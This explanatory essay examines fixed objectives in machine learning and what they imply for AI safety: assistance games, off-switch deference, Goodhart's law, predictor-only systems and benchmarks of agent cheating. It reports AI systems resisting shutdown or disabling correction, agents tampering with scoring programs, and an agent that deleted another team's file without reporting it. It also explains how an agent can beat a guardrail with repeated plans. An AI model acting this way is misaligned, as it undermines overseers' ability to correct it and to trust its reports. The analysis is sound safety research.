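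After deployment, the hospital should record each forecast, whether the doctor saw it, and which treatment followed. Without these records, engineers cannot tell which outcomes the model influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving influenced outcomes less weight in later training, and looking for cases where doctors had no forecast or treated the patient despite a bad one. These cases may be unusual, so a small, randomly chosen group of patients without forecasts is a better comparison if the hospital can maintain one ethically. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting when a model's predictions change a stream of data.

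Reviewers of a recommendation system can ask how far into the future its target or reward extends. The platform can then randomly assign some users to a version that counts only the next click, and compare how the two groups' tastes change over several months. It should measure those tastes by showing both groups the same varied selection of items and asking them directly what they want to see, because their ordinary clicks depend on what each version offers them.

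## What the framing implies for making learned systems safe

A hospital that finds a fault in its pneumonia network can change the target or the training data and train a new one. Much of the writing about the standard model concerns systems that would be harder to correct because they act by themselves or are more capable than the people checking them. Russell would stop giving such systems fixed objectives. Maier and colleagues would limit how hard developers optimise them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would build systems that predict but do not act. Some critics think the standard model describes deep learning too poorly to guide safety work.

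### Leaving the objective open

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write what the two players jointly maximise as

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R\big(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta\big)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the machine's actions, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences. The machine starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as the person acts. The person's commands, corrections and decisions to do nothing are all evidence about $\theta$.

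Uncertainty about $\theta$ makes no difference by itself. Russell points out that if the machine can never learn more about $\theta$, it can average over the possibilities and optimise the average, which is another fixed objective. Averaging goes wrong when the machine could still get evidence about the person's preferences before it acts.

Suppose a hospital's program assigns a 50% chance that missing a case of pneumonia is as bad as 99 false alarms, and a 50% chance that it is as bad as 9. A patient has a 5% chance of pneumonia. The table shows the expected harm of each choice, measured in false alarms.

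| Choice | If a miss costs 99 | If a miss costs 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the patient | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Send the patient home | 4.95 | 0.45 | 2.70 |
| Ask about the cost, then choose | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

A program that averages will flag the patient, with an expected loss of 0.95. A program that asks first will flag the patient only if the answer is 99, which lowers the expected loss to 0.70, so asking is worth up to 0.25 of a false alarm. That is very little for one patient, but the same answer applies to every patient, and for 1,000 patients like this one it is worth up to 250 false alarms.

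For many patients, asking the question has no value. Under either penalty, a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia should be examined and one with a 0.5% chance should go home. The answer changes the decision only when the chance is between 1% and 10%. Its value is highest, about 0.41, at 1.8%, where the averaging program rates examining the patient and sending them home equally.

The answer must also be reliable. If the doctor's answer is right only 80% of the time, an answer of 9 leaves a 20% chance that the true figure is 99. The expected loss from a miss is then 27, the expected loss from sending the patient home is 1.35, and the program should still flag the patient. The answer gives some information about the loss from a miss but doesn't change the decision. For this patient, an answer of 9 is useful only if it is right more than eight times in nine.

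None of this requires a new network, because the hospital can account for the harm from each kind of error after training. The training objective stays fixed, and the hospital sets the decision rule once the doctor has answered. For a program that reads X-rays, Russell's proposal requires little more than reporting a probability and asking the right person a question, but it requires much more of a machine that acts on its own.

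### Whether an uncertain machine accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, studies a robot with three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −6 to the person, with equal odds. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 5. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action to the person,

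$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big]\ \ge\ \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

so the robot never does worse by leaving the decision to someone who knows $U$ and acts on it.

People do not always act on what they want. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth $5-8\varepsilon$, and the robot does better by acting at once when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.375. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that deference depends on the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's.

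Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on the dangers of AI, has a deeper objection, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out along with Russell's replies. The machine could instead prevent people from switching it off, study them until it has nothing more to learn, and then act on its conclusions. If those conclusions are wrong, nobody can correct them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the off-switch paper had already noted that a robot with other sources of the same information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

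Russell answered that a machine would become certain of a terrible objective only if its initial probabilities ruled out the true one. He added that even then, if they allowed an objective that secured 99.9% of what people want, people would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could stop deferring without becoming certain, because it stops once it expects no more useful evidence. He added that it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. According to the post, the central disagreement was over whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that they could not correct.

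This can easily happen with the X-ray program. Suppose a miss is really as bad as 999 false alarms, but the program gives every value except 99 and 9 a probability of zero. For a patient with a 0.5% chance of pneumonia, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is 4.995 for sending the patient home and 0.995 for flagging. Under both values the program considers, sending the patient home is the better choice, so it calculates that asking a question is worth nothing and never asks. Even if a doctor volunteered the figure of 999, updating by Bayes' theorem would leave its probability at zero.

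A machine can also be beyond correction when its list of possibilities does include the truth. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's shape needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. The robot gives the person's shape a probability of 0.3 and assumes that people act as though they were building alone. A block at the side is certain under the right shape and has a probability of one half under the wrong one, so it raises the robot's probability only to

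$$\frac{2\times 0.3}{2\times 0.3+0.7}\approx 0.46$$

The robot therefore finishes the wrong shape, and it would do the same if the person put a block on top. A robot that models people as choosing informative actions does better, because it infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have built upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where every goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others.

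Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty does not replace the need for a good starting set of possibilities. Russell's proposal still improves on a fixed objective when the machine has a lot to learn and people can teach it, as is the case with most assistants in use. It offers much less protection against a very capable machine that has already drawn the wrong conclusions.

### Assistance games in practice

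Before 2025, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training its building actions tended to be wrong. Their method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and a search program to choose moves based on these predictions.

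The table shows results with a simulated human partner, over 1,000 games per row. The fine-tuned assistant learned by imitating an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Building actions by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistance-game helper 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They particularly liked how the assistance-game helper responded to corrections. When a player broke one wrongly placed block, it often removed the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised fine-tuning, which used recordings of only nine games with an expert helper.

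AssistanceZero still uses supervised learning. The part of the network that predicts the plan trains with log loss on simulated games in which the training program has the correct plan. AssistanceZero's designers also wrote down the reward, which counts how many building steps remain, so they fixed what counts as helping even though they left open which house the person wants.

Language models can use similar reasoning to decide whether to ask a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, had a model list several things a user might mean, simulate the user's answer to a possible question, and ask only if the expected improvement outweighed the burden of asking. In simulated kitchen tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had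 examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

They also tested a version that chose questions by how much information the answers would give. On ambiguous factual questions, its answers were of similar quality but it asked users considerably more questions, as we would expect if some informative answers don't affect any decision. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they had more time to think, and seem to have used that time refining an answer to their first interpretation. All the users were simulated, and the method looks only one question ahead.

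There are also limits on what efficient methods can achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gives efficient learning procedures for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient procedure can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee holds only if the person follows the prescribed procedure too. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant, so the guarantee doesn't cover recommendation systems that change their users' preferences.

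Critics say that inferring what people want from their behaviour only moves the problem, because somebody still has to specify how behaviour reveals what they want. A machine that assumes people never err would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. In the 2022 exchange, Russell replied that writing a correct algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but nobody has a way to check a machine's account of what people want that is as simple as checking a square root by multiplying it by itself.

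### Limiting how hard developers optimise

Maier and colleagues reject the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a network that satisfies its objective. They also think that any objective developers write down will differ somewhat from what the developers want. They argue from recent theorems about Goodhart's law that strong optimisation can turn a small mismatch into a large one. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it hard.

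Let $M$ be a network's score on the training objective, with higher scores better, and let $G$ be its real value to the developer. The theorems concern the gap between them and their correlation among the highest-scoring networks:

$$\xi=M-G,\qquad \rho_\alpha=\operatorname{corr}\big(M,G\ \big|\ M\text{ is in the top share }\alpha\big)$$

Stronger optimisation corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$. If extreme values are more common in $G$ than in $\xi$, optimisation remains useful as $\alpha$ approaches zero. As extreme values of $\xi$ become more common, the correlation first shrinks to zero, so further optimisation achieves nothing, and then becomes negative, so it does harm. In the worst case, the expected value of $G$ falls without limit. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka proved these theorems for particular families of probability distributions.

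More optimisation can make the outcome worse, as a made-up example shows. A developer trains many networks and keeps the one with the highest score. For 999 networks in 1,000, the score equals the real value, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining one in 1,000 exploits a loophole that gives it a score of 8 but a real value of −5.

| Networks compared | Average score of the winner | Average real value of the winner |
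|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 6.25 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 8.00 | −5.00 |

Comparing 100 networks is better than comparing 10, but comparing 1,000 is much worse, even though the winning score keeps rising. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know in advance where this turning point is, because they cannot write down $G$. They therefore propose limiting the optimisation of general-purpose systems, which developers could do by stopping training early or by restricting what the network can represent.

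The theorems do not establish which case a real system falls into. Maier and colleagues think the harmful one is a plausible default, since a general-purpose system can go wrong in any of the many respects that its objective leaves out. Their suspicion is reasonable, but ignorance about how common extreme gaps are is not evidence that they are common. Results about extremes also need a further argument before they apply to a network trained with cross-entropy. Maier and colleagues turn a loss $L$ into the score $e^{-L}$, which cannot exceed 1 if the loss is never negative, so the score has no extreme high values.

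Goodhart's law applies to supervised predictors, but usually in a milder form. A network that predicts medical costs can get worse at finding the sickest patients as it learns which towns spend less on care. The damage stops growing once the network predicts costs perfectly.

### From a bad score to a loss of control

Maier and colleagues argue that a poor result could lead to a loss of control through instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on, resisting changes and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Training for high performance would then favour systems that resist correction, and people would lose control once the systems became better at resisting than people are at correcting them.

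This step fails for the pneumonia network. Its outputs for X-rays have no effect on whether engineers switch it off, and switching it off doesn't change its score on the training examples, so training doesn't favour resistance. The argument fits agents that carry out long tasks and get a lower reward when interrupted. Even such an agent would learn to resist only if it met opportunities to avoid interruption during training or generalised to them from something else it learned.

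Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown, and others in which reasoning models told to beat a strong chess program tampered with the game's files or exploited similar flaws to register a win. These experiments show that current training can produce this behaviour, but not that it grows steadily with optimisation, which the argument for a limit requires. Maier and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on instrumental convergence, which they acknowledge some philosophers dispute.

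Their best reply is that a loss of control would be irreversible, so developers should not wait for proof. But if developers don't know where the turning point is, they can't tell whether a given limit comes before it. Early stopping can also preserve a fault, because networks often learn simple shortcuts first. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning early, but they found the stopping point by testing saved copies of the model for misalignment. In the example above, a developer who could measure the real value of each winner would also notice the decline and go back to comparing 100 networks. The argument is therefore a better case for frequent checks with a measure that training does not use, and for a wide safety margin where a failure would be permanent, than for a general cap on optimisation.

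### Systems that only predict

If trouble comes from machines that pursue objectives in the world, developers could try to build machines that only answer questions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would answer questions using those theories, weighted by their probability. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it.

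One proposed use is a guardrail for AI agents. The system estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and a simple program blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose the threshold is 5%. A theory with a probability of 90% gives the action a 1% chance of causing harm, while a rival theory with a probability of 10% gives it a 60% chance. The program would allow the action if the estimate came from the more probable theory alone. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by each theory's probability, gives 6.9%, so the program blocks the action.

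Training a network to predict text would not be enough, because it would learn to repeat common mistakes, such as the wrong year that a bridge opened. Scientist AI would have to treat web pages as evidence of what people wrote, and the true year as an unknown that no label supplies. It would then need good initial probabilities for how people come to write false things. Assistance games have much the same difficulty with preferences.

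Hubinger and four co-authors explored a plan closer to existing language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A language model trained only to predict can produce useful work if the prompt describes a situation in which such work would exist. For example, the prompt might be the opening of an excellent research paper on AI safety. The main danger they discuss is that the model may predict text written by another AI, possibly one with bad aims.

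Asking for better work makes the model more likely to infer that the author is an AI. Suppose the model estimates that AIs write 20% of papers on some subject, and that an AI's paper is ten times as likely as a human's to be outstanding. Once the prompt specifies an outstanding paper, the probability of an AI author rises from 20% to 71%. Developers can describe a setting in which advanced AI does not exist, but that setting becomes less believable the more the work exceeds what people could have written.

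The authors also worried about self-fulfilling predictions. Two authors, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, later studied scoring rules for such predictions, and Hudson's experiments with competing forecasters tested one remedy on small networks. This is useful progress on one part of the plan, but in a very artificial setting.

An obvious objection is that people want things done, and a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, and repeat. Defenders can reply that the goal is in the short program, where people can read and change it. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights, although a readable goal may still be a bad one.

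Guardrails are also more likely to fail when an agent can propose many plans. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 100, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 100 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Searching for a plan that passes is optimisation against the predictor, so the designers must also limit how many attempts an agent gets.

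### Whether the framing fits deep learning

Russell, Maier and Bengio all treat the pursuit of objectives as the source of danger. Alex Turner objects that a training signal changes the computations inside a network and need not become its goal. If he is right, safety researchers who concentrate on writing a better objective may neglect other things that determine how a network behaves.

Several experiments support the critics. Training on insecure code made some models broadly misaligned but not others, even though the loss function was the same. Models trained to predict orbits also learned different methods under the same loss function. In both cases the data mattered in a way that nobody could have predicted from the objective alone.

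In the 2022 exchange, Yudkowsky also made the more practical complaint that developers train modern systems by gradient descent on a score, which leaves no obvious place for uncertainty about what people want. Russell replied that this was true only of systems built purely by deep learning. AssistanceZero has since shown one way to combine deep learning with such uncertainty, using a neural network to supply the uncertainty and a search program to act on it. However, its designers had a collection of known house plans and could simulate as many games with them as they needed, while nobody has a comparable collection of true human preferences.

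Still, the critics' point is about what goes on inside networks, and much of the standard model's value doesn't depend on that. Obermeyer and colleagues made a cost predictor much less biased by changing its target, without needing a theory of the algorithm's goals. It is nearly always worth asking what a predictor's objective measures and whom it leaves out. The framing becomes misleading when people infer a network's goals from its objective alone.

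### Counting the agents that cheat

Current AI agents can be tested for how often they pass a task without serving its purpose. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

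The results below come from the tracker and from press reports, including InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

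An average over 25 scenarios can hide a serious fault. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same. A company that wants to use one of these agents needs the results for the scenarios closest to its own work.

The measure also counts runs with cheating, not tasks that an agent passed without doing what people wanted. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, separated the two on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. With a strict warning, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the prompts that forbade it. The UK's AI Security Institute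 found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test.

These figures support the warning from Wiener, Russell and Maier that a system can meet the stated test and miss the purpose. They also partly support the critics, because all five models in the table come from broadly similar methods, yet their rates differ by a factor of almost eighty, and the two Google DeepMind models are far apart. Optimising fixed objectives does not by itself determine how often an agent cheats, so the details of training and testing must matter a great deal.

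The tracker provides very little evidence about supervised training, because developers finish training such agents with reinforcement learning. InternetUA links the cheating mainly to this last stage. It also reports an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The link to reinforcement learning is plausible, because a reward for passing a test also rewards passing it dishonestly, while training by imitation encourages cheating only if the example answers contain it. But the tracker tests only finished agents, so a high score could also come from bad examples or from the instructions and tools around the model.

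A developer could separate these causes by saving a copy of the model after each training stage and testing each one in the same scenarios with the same tools. If the copy that had only imitated good answers rarely cheated and the final one often did, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. The test would need tasks that the earlier copy can also complete honestly, since a copy too weak to find a loophole will look well behaved.
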